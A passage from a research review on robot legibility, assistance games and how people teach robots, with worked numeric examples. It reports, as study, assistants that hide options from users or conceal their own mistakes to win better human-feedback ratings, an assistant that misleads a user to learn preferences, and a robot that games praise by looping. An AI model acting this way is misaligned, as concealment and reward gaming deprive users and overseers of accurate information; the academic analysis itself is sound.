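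Their remedy is to cap the cost of the path and maximise legibility below the cap. To find a suitable cap, they showed each of 320 online participants a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals, along a path planned with one of seven caps. Participants stopped the video when they felt sure of the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher. The average score peaked at a cap of 40, in the units of the paper's cost function, and higher caps, up to 320, brought no further gain. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were most accurate and most confident with a cap of 40. With a cap of 320, they were more inclined to believe the robot was heading for neither goal.

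The formula also depends on knowing which paths people consider efficient. In an experiment in the 2014 paper, 432 people watched videos of a dot, a human arm or HERB, a two-armed robot. On the same kind of score, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have earned 2.5. The difference was significant but small compared with the variation among people. Participants agreed that the straight path was more predictable for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five other people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, each described a different path. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to avoid knocking over the other object.

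These experiments measured how quickly people guessed a goal in a video, but in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people filled tea orders alongside a real robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and gather the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. The time to complete the order fell too, but not significantly. Some people who had identified the cup early lost part of the time they had gained by looking back at the robot to check. When the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference.

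Participants in the tea study also rated the legible motion as at least as predictable as the straight reach. The researchers suggest that people came to see the motion that was easier to work with as the one they had expected. In an online follow-up where nobody had to infer a goal, participants chose the straight reach as the expected motion about 70% of the time. When designers ask users whether a robot moves "as expected", the answers may therefore reflect how easy the robot was to work with.

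### Corrections, adjustable motion and other signals

If legible motion reveals a robot's goal early, people should be able to correct its mistakes early too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 people in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape in the matching hole, and could push the arm elsewhere if it seemed about to fail. The robot was on course to succeed in either 25% or 75% of attempts, and its motion was predictable, legible or illegible. In the illegible condition, it headed towards holes other than its actual target. Ten people were assigned to each of the six combinations of success rate and motion type. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them, although its movements were planned in advance.

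The study found no evidence that legible motion led to earlier corrections or helped people judge when to intervene. People corrected the more competent robot an average of 13.6 seconds into a legible movement and 13.5 seconds into a predictable one. Competence had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction from what the researchers had expected. People corrected the competent robot earlier and missed 3% of its failures, compared with 11% of the incompetent robot's. They also interrupted 10% of the competent robot's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2% of the incompetent robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

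The timing of the corrections suggests why legibility made so little difference. Whether the motion was legible or predictable, people intervened when about 15% of the competent robot's path remained, and only 4 or 5% of the incompetent robot's. By then, either kind of motion has made the goal fairly obvious. The supervisors had little use for the extra information in legible motion because they could wait and still correct the robot in time. The result may be different when a late correction has serious consequences. With groups of only ten people, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

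Researchers have proposed many ways to generate legible motion. *Through the Clutter* (2024) cites a comparison of ten, in which a method by Bodden and colleagues did best. Most methods aim for the single most legible path, but a robot that works mostly alone has no reason to take that longer path every time. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) add a setting that ranges from −1 (most ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (most legible).

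To make legibility adjustable, they generated many different curved paths to each target and ranked them by how strongly each point on the path indicated that target over its alternatives. They then trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path step by step, to produce paths of a requested rank. A second model converts the path into arm movements. In simulated reaching tasks, adjusting the requested rank changed the legibility score smoothly, and the highest setting matched an earlier method built only for maximum legibility.

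The dial was not tested with people, so it is only known to control a score, and the studies with large caps showed that a score can keep rising after people have become confused. The robot would also need a way to choose the setting. In an assistance game, the shared reward would determine it: the robot should bend its path as long as helping the person decide sooner is worth more than the extra distance. Shi and colleagues mention that the ambiguous end of the dial can also be useful in adversarial situations, where a robot may benefit from concealing its goal.

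A robot can often simply announce what it is about to do. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) asked 210 online participants to watch clips of Spot, a four-legged robot, and predict its next action. The clips showed Spot at a crosswalk, making a turn, passing a pedestrian or starting to move.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body motion | 44% |
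| Lights | 58% |
| Speech | 82% |
| Text on the robot | 88% |

Body motion tripled accuracy to 44%, but people felt slightly less confident than with no signal (about 4.2 versus 4.7 on a seven-point scale). The motion consisted of leaning, crouching and gestures rather than an optimised path, so 44% is not the upper limit for legible motion. Combining several signals was no more accurate than using speech or text alone.

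A robot that can say "turning left", like a human who can state θ, has little reason to act inefficiently. Speech and text have drawbacks, though. Cohen and colleagues point to noise, language differences and people who can't see the display, and they warn that online videos may make explicit signals look more effective than they would be on a street. Motion needs no extra equipment, and people can see it from most directions.

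### Showing people what the robot values

A legible reach reveals one goal. A passenger in a self-driving car needs to know something more general, such as how the car weighs speed against distance from other vehicles. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, have the car teach this by example. The car's reward is a weighted sum of features with weights θ*. The passenger starts with a prior over θ and updates it after watching the car drive. The car chooses the driving situations E₁, …, E_n that maximise

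P(θ* | the car's best paths in E₁, …, E_n).

An empty road is a poor example because every version of the car would stay in its lane at the speed limit. When merging in traffic, an aggressive car speeds up and cuts in, while a defensive one brakes and merges behind. In every situation the car drives optimally for θ*. Like Cakmak and Lopes's teacher, it chooses only where to demonstrate, so the examples take time but don't require it to drive badly.

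The hard part is predicting what a person will infer. A machine running exact IRL would reject every θ for which the observed path is not optimal. If one candidate θ leads the car to keep 3.0 metres from its neighbour and another leads it to keep 2.9, the machine could tell them apart from one example. A teaching algorithm that assumed such a learner would then move on, even though a person would see no difference between the two.

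Huang and colleagues therefore modelled people as approximate learners. In some models, the person rejects θ only if its best path differs from the observed one by more than a threshold. In others, the probability of θ falls gradually as the difference d grows, in proportion to exp(−λd). They measured the difference by reward, by the physical distance between the paths, or by strategy, with all ways of cutting in counted as the same strategy.

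In a user study, people saw the chosen examples and then predicted the car's behaviour in new situations. Examples chosen with one approximate model taught people significantly better than those chosen with exact inference, and the other approximate models did about as well as exact inference. The best results came from combining an approximate model with a requirement to show every strategy the car might use. Someone who has only seen the car cut in may not realise that it sometimes brakes and merges behind.

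### Acting to learn

A robot can also accept a lower reward now to learn about the person. This is worthwhile if the reward it gives up is less than the reward it expects to gain from better decisions later. A human who is teaching makes the same comparison but knows the reward parameter θ, whereas the robot has to average over the values of θ it considers possible and the reactions it might see.

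The simplest way for a robot to probe what a person wants is to ask a question, such as "coffee or tea?" in a kitchen. But a self-driving car can't question the driver of another car. Sadigh and colleagues studied self-driving cars that nudge towards a driver to find out whether the driver is attentive. Attention is a temporary state rather than a goal, but the car can keep and update a belief about it just as it would about a goal.

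Suppose a self-driving car wants to merge in front of another driver and estimates a 50% chance that the driver is attentive. Compared with waiting for a gap, merging immediately saves 10 seconds if the driver is attentive and loses 20 if not, because the car has to break off. Merging immediately therefore loses 5 seconds on average, so without further information the car should wait.

Now suppose a nudge takes 2 seconds, and that an attentive driver slows down in response 80% of the time and a distracted one 10% of the time. A car that nudges, and then merges only if the driver slows down, saves

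0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 − 2 = 1 second

on average, which is better than waiting. If the car were already 90% sure that the driver was attentive, merging immediately would save 7 seconds and nudging first only 5. The calculation should also count the other driver's alarm. Unlike the robot in a CIRL game, a car that counts only its own time has no reason to care about this, and it would nudge too often.

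A probe can also extend over a whole task. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a robot that can't observe the reward it shares with a human. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy, and the human sees the policy and responds. In one example, the human tries to reach a target in a maze, and the robot decides which doors to unlock. By choosing a policy, the robot in effect designs the maze and then watches which way the human goes.

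The kitchen example shows why this can help. Suppose the robot can park a trolley in the middle cell, and the person always walks efficiently. Without the trolley, the person steps up, the robot has to guess, and the total averages 9. With the trolley in the way, the person has to step left for coffee or right for tea, so the robot always picks the right switch. The walk earns 6 instead of 7, but the total rises to 10. The pair also earns 10 when the person deliberately steps left to teach the robot, but here the person is only walking efficiently to the machine.

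Kleine Büning and colleagues let the robot repeat this over many episodes. After each episode, the robot rules out every reward under which the human's response would not have been optimal in that maze, and uses the remaining rewards to choose its next policy. Larian and colleagues showed that one environment can leave a reward ambiguous however much feedback a person gives there, but this robot can change the environment. In experiments on mazes and randomly generated problems, the robot estimated the reward much better than standard IRL. The method works well only if the robot's policy strongly affects where the human's actions lead. It also relies on the human understanding that policy before responding, which is a demanding requirement outside a maze with visible doors.

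A robot may also make a task harder so that the *person* learns. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built a coach that shares control of a simulated racing drone and sometimes reduces its help to let the learner make mistakes. In a study of 33 people, 40 minutes of training with this coach cut unaided lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods. This is not an assistance game, because the learner is rewarded for flying well now, with help, while the coach is rewarded for how well the learner would fly alone. An assistant that shared the learner's reward would reduce its help only if that reward included later flights without help.

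### Assistants that reduce what a person sees

In the CIRL game, both players see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) give each player separate and possibly incomplete observations. They ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would ever choose to show the human less.

Emmons and colleagues call an assistant's action *observation-interfering* if another available action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the human more information. One observation is more informative than another if someone who had it could reproduce the other from it, for example by deleting or scrambling parts, but not the other way round. They prove that in some games every optimal pair of policies includes an interfering action, so an assistant that always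 chooses the more informative action cannot be part of an optimal pair in those games.

In one example, a user lists the available versions of CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics chips. Only some are compatible with the user's other software. The assistant knows which ones, but it can only hide entries from the list. Suppose two of the five available versions are compatible. A user who picks at random from the full list succeeds 40% of the time, but always succeeds if the assistant hides the three incompatible versions.

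Considered alone, the action of hiding the entries removes information, because the user could have produced the shorter list from the longer one. But if the user knows the assistant's *policy* of hiding exactly the incompatible versions, they can learn from the shorter list which versions are compatible, which they couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's does not interfere. The familiar principle that extra information can't hurt a single rational decision-maker still holds for policies in this sense.

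The assistant needs to hide entries only because it knows something the user doesn't and has no better way to communicate it. If the assistant has no private information, or can send any message without losing reward, some optimal pair of policies contains no interfering actions. In another example, the assistant installs CUDA on a machine where error logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user can then do nothing or run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment averages −0.5, so the user does nothing. The optimal assistant turns on logging, which reveals its own failures to the user. The user then runs the experiment only when it will work, and the average is 0.5.

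These results assume that the human plays optimally too. When the human does not, the assistant has other reasons to interfere, such as learning the human's preferences. For example, a user might be choosing between two computers in a cluster, both built for ordinary processors. The user cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics chips and only a little about the brand of processor, so the assistant would learn only the minor preference from the choice. By making one machine look like a graphics machine, the assistant can observe the important preference instead, which helps it choose machines for the user later.

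This is a probe like the trolley, but it misleads the user about the options, and it interferes at the level of the whole policy. The user could in principle make it unnecessary by using the choice as a code, where picking the first machine means "I prefer graphics chips", but Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible without prior agreement. They also note that asking before every decision would be tiresome. But a single question would settle a lasting preference like this one, and they prove that there is no reason to interfere if both sides can communicate freely.

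Human error can give an assistant another reason to show the user less information. Suppose a command has two options. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the user a full manual, which identifies the better option and gives its value, or a short summary, which only identifies the better option. With the summary, the better option is worth 4 on average, and a Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 picks it 98.2% of the time, for an average of 3.93. With the manual, the user picks it 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86, so the assistant does slightly better by showing the summary.

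The gain in this example comes entirely from the Boltzmann assumption that people make more mistakes when they know that little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues explain the example by noting that people may misread a long manual, but their calculation does not include reading difficulty. The paper has no human participants, so it does not test whether real users make more mistakes when the stakes are low.

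In one simulation, the human picks one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers. The human sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant can hide products, which steers the human away from bad ones but also discards what the human knew about them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding any product lowered the reward. The more the assistant knew, the more products it should hide to maximize the reward, up to a point. If the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide all but one product, making the choice for them.

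It is therefore hard to judge an assistant by a single action. An assistant that removes lines from a list may be filtering out bad options or concealing its own mistakes to get better ratings, and the omission looks the same either way. Emmons and colleagues note that such concealment can happen when developers train systems on human feedback. To tell filtering from concealment, an observer would have to know what else the assistant could have done, what it knew, and what it would have shown if the facts had been different. An assistant can also withhold information by doing nothing. For example, an assistant that knows a door is locked could show the human by trying the handle, and if it doesn't, the human remains uninformed.

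A human who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, meaning that things they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Emmons and colleagues therefore describe the assistant's behavior as interference rather than deception. But users rarely know an assistant's policy. Someone who thinks the shortened CUDA list is complete will install a version that works, but may also tell a colleague that the missing versions no longer exist. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they have filtered something and let users override it. An assistant that can mark a version "incompatible" could do that instead of hiding it.

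## What people do when they know they are teaching

Unlike the simulated humans in most CIRL research, real people have to guess what a robot will infer from their actions, and they may not want to give up anything to teach it. In 2016, Ho and colleagues compared people who were demonstrating a task with people who were only doing it. In their opening example, someone cooking a chicken for dinner works as efficiently as hygiene allows, while someone teaching a beginner to cook one makes sure the beginner sees them wash their hands thoroughly after touching the raw meat.

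### Doing, observing and showing

Ho and colleagues build their model of a teacher in three steps. *Doing* describes a Boltzmann-rational person with no audience. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. *Observing* describes an onlooker who, like the literal robot, assumes that the person is just doing the task, and who starts with equal belief in every possible θ. *Showing* describes a teacher who wants this onlooker to arrive at the true θ, and who picks a path with probability

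P_show(path | θ) = P_obs(θ | path)^α / Σ P_obs(θ | path′)^α,

where the sum runs over all the paths the teacher considers. The parameter α plays the same role as β: the higher it is, the more reliably the teacher picks the most revealing path.

The third step comes from research on teaching concepts by example. If someone draws three even numbers at random from a finite list, with replacement, they are as likely to get 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. Someone teaching the concept of even numbers should prefer the second set, because the first would suggest that the concept is "the number 2".

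The paper's appendix applies the model to a grid three cells wide and two deep. The person starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the possible goals, X and Y, are in the top corners. The person can reach either goal in two steps, by an outer route (sideways, then up) or an inner route (up, then sideways). Ho and colleagues prove that a teacher will favour the outer route to X if two conditions hold. Someone simply heading for X must take the outer route at least as often as the inner one, and someone who wants Y but ends up at X by mistake must get there more often by the inner route. The doing probabilities below are invented to meet both conditions.

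| Path | Doing, if the goal is X | Doing, if the goal is Y | Onlooker's belief in X | Showing X, α = 1 | Showing X, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer route to X | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Inner route to X | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Inner route to Y | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Outer route to Y | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

A person who only wants to reach X has no reason to prefer either route, but a person who is also teaching has a reason not to go up first. People who want Y often go up first, so an onlooker who sees a step up still thinks the goal might be Y, even when the path ends at X.

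The showing formula has no term for the reward earned along the way. A long path counts against a teacher only if it misleads the onlooker, so this teacher is closer to the ones in machine teaching than to the human in a CIRL game. The model therefore predicts loops when extra steps carry almost no penalty. Suppose one step is three times as likely under the true goal as under its rival, and the step back is equally likely under both. Going back and forth three times raises the onlooker's belief in the true goal from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.90, then 0.96.

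### Two experiments on a grid

For the first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people online and excluded one whose data were incomplete. Participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. The Do group knew which goal held the reward and earned a bonus for reaching it. The Show group knew it too, but their bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, some routes pointed clearly to that goal while others would also have suited a neighbouring one. The Show group took the revealing route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, and the Do group 1.05 times. (The paper scores both goals out of 3, although the trial order it lists includes one of them only twice.)

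Reaching a goal reveals it anyway, so the Show group was signalling something the partner would learn a few steps later. Show participants also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, where the model predicted no difference between the groups. Ho and colleagues suggest that swerving lets people then turn and head conspicuously straight for the goal. The researchers noticed this pattern only when they looked at the paths, so it needs a separate test.

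In the second experiment, people taught the values of coloured tiles. Reaching the yellow tile earned 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), and white tiles were always safe. After practising, 29 people in the Do group and 29 in the Show group crossed the grid once for each of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours, knowing each time which colours were safe. The Show group also learned that a partner would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that the partner's points would add to their own bonus.

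| Measure | Do | Show |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles after the first one | 82% | 87% |

All three differences were significant, but the loops stand out. People in the Do group almost never returned to a tile. In the Show group, many went back and forth between safe tiles of different colours, and some took more than 25 steps to reach the goal.

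The two groups nevertheless earned similar total rewards (p = 0.80), because steps on safe tiles lost no points. Someone could circle over them for as long as they liked and still collect all 10 points, using only extra time. In the first experiment, too, the revealing routes did not have to be longer, and the Show group's bonus depended only on the partner. Both experiments are good evidence that people will signal when they lose little or nothing by it, but much weaker evidence that they will give up reward to teach, which the office-supplies game requires.

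Ho and colleagues fitted both models to both groups to check whether the Show group was just careless or playful. The showing model fitted the Show group better, even though the doing model can produce random wandering if β is low enough. The doing model was the better fit for the Do group.

A revised model in Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, puts the task reward back in. At each step, their teacher receives

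R + κ(b′ − b),

where R is the ordinary reward, b and b′ are the onlooker's belief in the truth before and after the step, and κ is how much the teacher cares about informing the onlooker. A teacher with a small κ will loop over safe tiles but won't step on a dangerous one to make a point. The payoff in a CIRL game has no such term. When the researchers applied the revised model to the 2016 data, the concern for the onlooker's belief significantly improved the fit for seven of the eight tile combinations in the Show group and for one in the Do group.

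### Who learns from these demonstrations

The 2016 paper also gave the demonstrations to an ordinary IRL algorithm, which recovered the true tile values more accurately from the Show group.

This result depends on Ho and colleagues' decision not to let the algorithm give a positive value to any tile except the goal. Otherwise, it could have explained someone who kept circling over orange and purple tiles by inferring that they liked standing there. Without that option, the best explanation for a loop was that those tiles did no harm. So a robot that isn't designed to recognize teaching can still learn more from a teacher, at least when its designers have ruled out this misreading in advance. Researchers have since used the same demonstrations to compare literal and pragmatic robots.

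Human observers also learned more from deliberate teaching. In the 2018 study, new participants each watched one of the 464 recorded demonstrations and judged which colours were safe. The researchers told half of them that the person was trying to show them the colours. Watching someone from the Show group multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5. Being told that the demonstration was meant to teach multiplied them by about 1.14, an effect that was only just statistically significant. If an observer would otherwise be right 70% of the time, watching someone from the Show group would raise accuracy to about 78%, and being told about the teaching would raise it to about 73%. On this task, most of the benefit came from the teacher's behaviour rather than from the observer knowing that it was meant to teach.

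### Teaching that costs points

In a later experiment, reported in *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), people could lose points on the task by teaching. 80 people crossed a grid to reach a tile worth 50 points, losing 1 point for every step and 10 for every red tile. From a green "jumper" tile, a player sometimes moved two cells at once and so could clear a red tile. In some rounds the jumpers were strong and worked three times out of four, while in others they were weak and worked one time in four. Players always knew which kind they had. The 41 people in the Show group also had a partner who would watch them and say whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and these players won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

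Suppose a player on a strong jumper can walk round a red tile in three steps, losing 3 points. If the player jumps instead, there is a 75% chance of success, which takes one step and loses 1 point. A failed jump takes two steps and lands on red, which loses 2 points for the steps and 10 for the tile. A player who jumps therefore loses 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75 points on average, 0.75 more than an efficient player, who walks round.

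The jump can be worth this because it reveals what the player expects. With a weak jumper, the same jump would lose 9.25 points on average, so hardly anyone would try it. Suppose an observer thinks players are twelve times as likely to attempt this jump with a strong jumper as with a weak one. A weak jumper is three times as likely to fail, so even if the jump fails, the odds still favour "strong" by 4 to 1. An observer who ignored intentions and only counted successes would learn just as much from a safe jump, so a teacher has a reason to take the risk only if the observer also considers why a player would attempt it.

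People in the Show group made about 0.7 more jumps per round than the Do group, and the odds that a given jump risked a red tile were about 2.7 times as high. When 320 other people watched the recordings, the Show group's demonstrations more than doubled their odds of answering correctly. Telling observers that the player was trying to teach them made no difference here. Ho and colleagues point out that there were only two possible answers, and that the demonstrations may have been good enough that interpreting them as teaching added little.

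This is the clearest evidence in these studies that people accept a risk to the task in order to teach. But the payoffs strongly favored teaching. A right answer from the partner was worth 100 points more than a wrong one, so raising the partner's chance of being right by less than one percentage point is enough to justify the jump in the example. We can't tell from the experiment whether people would still teach if the gain were only slightly larger than the loss, as it was in the office-supplies game when θ was close to the edge of the teaching interval. The players were also teaching a fact about the world rather than what they wanted.

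### Giving up money to train an AI

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people would give up money to change what a machine learns. The study used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones.

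In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told about half of the participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more of the offers of $3 or less but treated fairer offers the same way as the other group. The same shift appeared in a second experiment, among people training an AI that only others would face.

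Participants gave up real money by rejecting an offer, but very little. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 lost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. In the first experiment, they could also hope to earn it back because the later session promised a 15% bonus, which makes their choice much like the one in an apprenticeship game. The group that would never meet the AI could gain nothing for itself, so in a model of its choices θ would have to include some concern for strangers or for fairness itself.

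Rejecting an offer also differs from demonstrating a task. The participants were showing the AI how they respond to its proposals so that it would propose something else. A system that treated these rejections as their usual behavior would overestimate how much money they normally give up to refuse an unfair split.

Collecting separate data when people are not teaching may not fix this. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI still rejected unfair offers more often when they came back to play again, even though they knew their choices would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) describe it as an open question whether people make these changes deliberately or by intuition.

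### A robot that expects to be taught

Malik and colleagues tested their cooking game in a pilot study with 12 people. Each person cooked with two virtual robots, one that followed the CIRL solution and one that used IRL. Participants played four rounds of two turns with each robot, and the number of possible recipes ranged from two to five.

Across all rounds, the CIRL robot's advantage was not quite significant (p = 0.08). The two robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the CIRL robot did clearly better with five. This fits the theory, since an ambiguous ingredient matters more when it leaves more dishes possible. But each person faced five recipes only once with each robot, so this result comes from 12 attempts with each robot.

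Malik and colleagues told participants whether they were working with a "student" robot, which expected to be taught, or an "observer" robot, which would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could. The pilot therefore can't show that people start teaching without a prompt. But many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots. One said she was "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" whichever robot she had. If these accounts are accurate, people taught even the robot that did not expect it, and the student robot did better because it interpreted their actions as teaching.

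Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student robot, and they rated it higher on every scale, including trust and fluency. The labels may have contributed, because a robot introduced as a student could seem more attentive before it did anything. Ten of the 12 had a technical background. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary and note that a two-turn task may make teaching unusually easy.

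### Teaching habits that suit people better than robots

People learn to teach by teaching other people, who notice when someone is trying to show them something. Ho and colleagues use their 2020 model to explain an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult tidied up in front of young children and a wooden block ended up on some paperclips, which stuck to it. In one version, the adult dropped the block and said "Oops!" In another, the adult placed it there silently, and in a third, the adult said "Look, watch this" before placing it. The children then got similar blocks that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds tried hardest to pick up paperclips with these blocks after the third version, and about equally hard after the other two. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern. According to the model, the four-year-olds persisted because they treated what they saw as evidence the adult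 had chosen to show them.

A robot running ordinary IRL draws the same conclusion from a path whether or not the person said "watch this". A similar mismatch arises when people train robots with praise and criticism. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) reviews evidence that people use this feedback to communicate what they want, but many learning algorithms treat it as reward. Suppose someone praises a robot for each step towards a door, meaning "keep going". A robot that tries to collect praise may get more by stepping back and forth than by going through the door. The paper describes this mismatch as systematic, so a designer can't treat it as noise that averages out. It also points out that teachers adapt their signals to an imperfect robot, so recordings of their teaching partly reflect these workarounds.

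Novices also struggle to adapt their teaching to what the robot has already learned. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024), people demonstrated movement skills to a robot. Most began with large movements aimed straight at the target, and the researchers note that such extreme examples are common when people teach. Later, most participants without guidance varied only the direction of their movements, so their new demonstrations taught the robot little. Participants guided by a teaching algorithm learned to vary both direction and size. Their improvement lasted and carried over to other skills, which suggests that the unguided group lacked information about the robot more than teaching ability.

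Another approach is to tell people what to teach. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people guided a robot arm that was learning to carry a mug of coffee. The experimenters asked them to demonstrate, as specifically as possible, only what the robot didn't understand, such as keeping away from a laptop. Such a demonstration may not be a good way to deliver coffee, and a robot that requested it has no reason to treat it as one.

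People could also explain the task in words. *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared verbal explanations with demonstrations in a cooperative teaching game. Explanations became less effective than demonstrations when teacher and learner perceived the objects differently, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance. A robot's sensors often register a scene differently from human eyes, so demonstrations may remain useful even with robots that understand speech.

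People also act inefficiently for reasons unrelated to teaching. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) had 40 non-experts in a public space operate a robot that added toppings to ice cream. Their demonstrations were far from optimal, partly because they made mistakes with the controls and partly because they were trying things out. A detour could be a lesson, a mistake, or an attempt to learn how the arm moves. Yu and colleagues propose asking people to report what percentage of the task is complete as they go. In their studies, this took no extra time or effort and identified behaviour that was harmless but unproductive. Progress reports alone would not distinguish teaching from other unproductive behaviour, though, because a detour made to teach doesn't bring the task closer to completion either.

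## What a robot misses when it reads every action as task-optimal

A literal robot assumes that the person is only doing the task, so it can explain a detour only as a mistake or as a sign that the person values something along the way. Ho and colleagues make this point in their 2020 work on communicative demonstrations, and add that an observer who expects to be taught can also explain the detour as an attempt to inform someone. A robot that lacks this third explanation can mistake a lesson for a preference. It can also learn too little from efficient actions, because it doesn't consider what the person could have done instead.

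### A detour read as a preference

In Ho and colleagues' experiment, the people who looped over safe tiles did so to show that the tiles were harmless. An invented example shows how inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can interpret such a loop. A yellow tile worth 10 points ends the task, and ordinary steps lose no points. An orange tile lies beside the route. The person can walk straight to yellow, cross orange once, or step on and off orange to visit it three times. Each visit is worth −2 points if orange is dangerous, 0 if it is safe and +1 if the person likes it. Orange is actually safe, and the person visits it three times to show this.

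The robot assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational in choosing among these three paths, with β at 1.

| Path | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe | Probability if liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to yellow | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| One visit to orange | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Three visits to orange | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

If the robot starts with equal belief in all three values, then after three visits its belief that the person likes orange is

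0.84 / (0.002 + 0.33 + 0.84) ≈ 0.72.

The robot's belief that orange is merely safe falls to 28%. A robot whose designers had ruled out positive values would have ended up 99% sure that orange was safe.

The mistake matters when the robot does the task itself. It values each visit to orange at about 0.71 on average, so fifteen visits are worth more than reaching yellow. Since steps carry no penalty, it would keep revisiting orange until time ran out.

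A method that looks for the single best-fitting value does even worse, because the loop becomes more likely as the value of orange rises, so the estimate has no upper limit. Ho and colleagues avoided this by ruling out positive values for every tile except the goal. In the example, this would make the estimate exactly zero, which is correct. The restriction works only because nobody in the experiment had a reason to like a coloured tile. A household robot can't use the same restriction, because its user might enjoy taking a scenic route.

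A person who knew how this robot reasoned would not loop. One visit to orange raises the robot's belief that orange is safe to 0.59, compared with 0.27 for walking straight to yellow and 0.28 for looping. Looping teaches best only when the learner is deciding between "safe" and "dangerous", which is how the experiment described the problem to participants. The robot misreads looping because it considers a different set of possible answers than the person does.

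Telling the robot that the person is teaching doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the robot expects a teacher to pick paths in proportion to how strongly each would convince a literal robot that considers the same three possibilities. Its belief that the person likes orange then rises slightly, to 0.75, because someone who wanted to teach a liking for orange would have had even more reason to loop.

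Ho and colleagues call this kind of strengthening inferential amplification, and use it to explain an experiment by Király and colleagues. Infants watched an adult turn on a light by touching it with their head. When the adult had first called the infant's name and made eye contact, infants copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands were free than if they were holding a blanket. Without those cues, infants showed no such difference. If an adult with free hands uses their head anyway and wants the infant to notice, they are presumably showing that using the head matters.

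To interpret the loop correctly, the robot has to know which question the person is answering. Suppose it knows that the person is answering "safe or dangerous?" and always loops when the answer is "safe". It then assigns a probability of 0.54 to orange being merely safe and 0.46 to the person liking it. The loop is now barely evidence that the person likes orange, but it doesn't rule that out, because someone who liked orange would probably loop too. The robot would learn more by watching the same person when they have no reason to teach, because someone who finds orange merely safe walks straight past it 33% of the time, compared with only 4% for someone who likes it.

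### How little one efficient action can reveal

A literal robot can also make mistakes when the person acts efficiently. In Lazarski and Fisac's block-building game, two blocks are already stacked, and the human places one more before the robot places the last. The L shape needs one of these blocks on top and one at the side, in either order, while the squat shape needs both at the side.

Suppose the human wants the squat shape, to which the robot initially gives probability b. The human places a block at the side. The literal robot works out how likely this was under each goal:

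- A perfectly rational human working alone towards the squat shape would always choose the side, so the probability is 1.
- A perfectly rational human working alone towards the L could start with either block, so the probability is 1/2.

Bayes' rule gives the robot's new belief in the squat shape:

b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × 1/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

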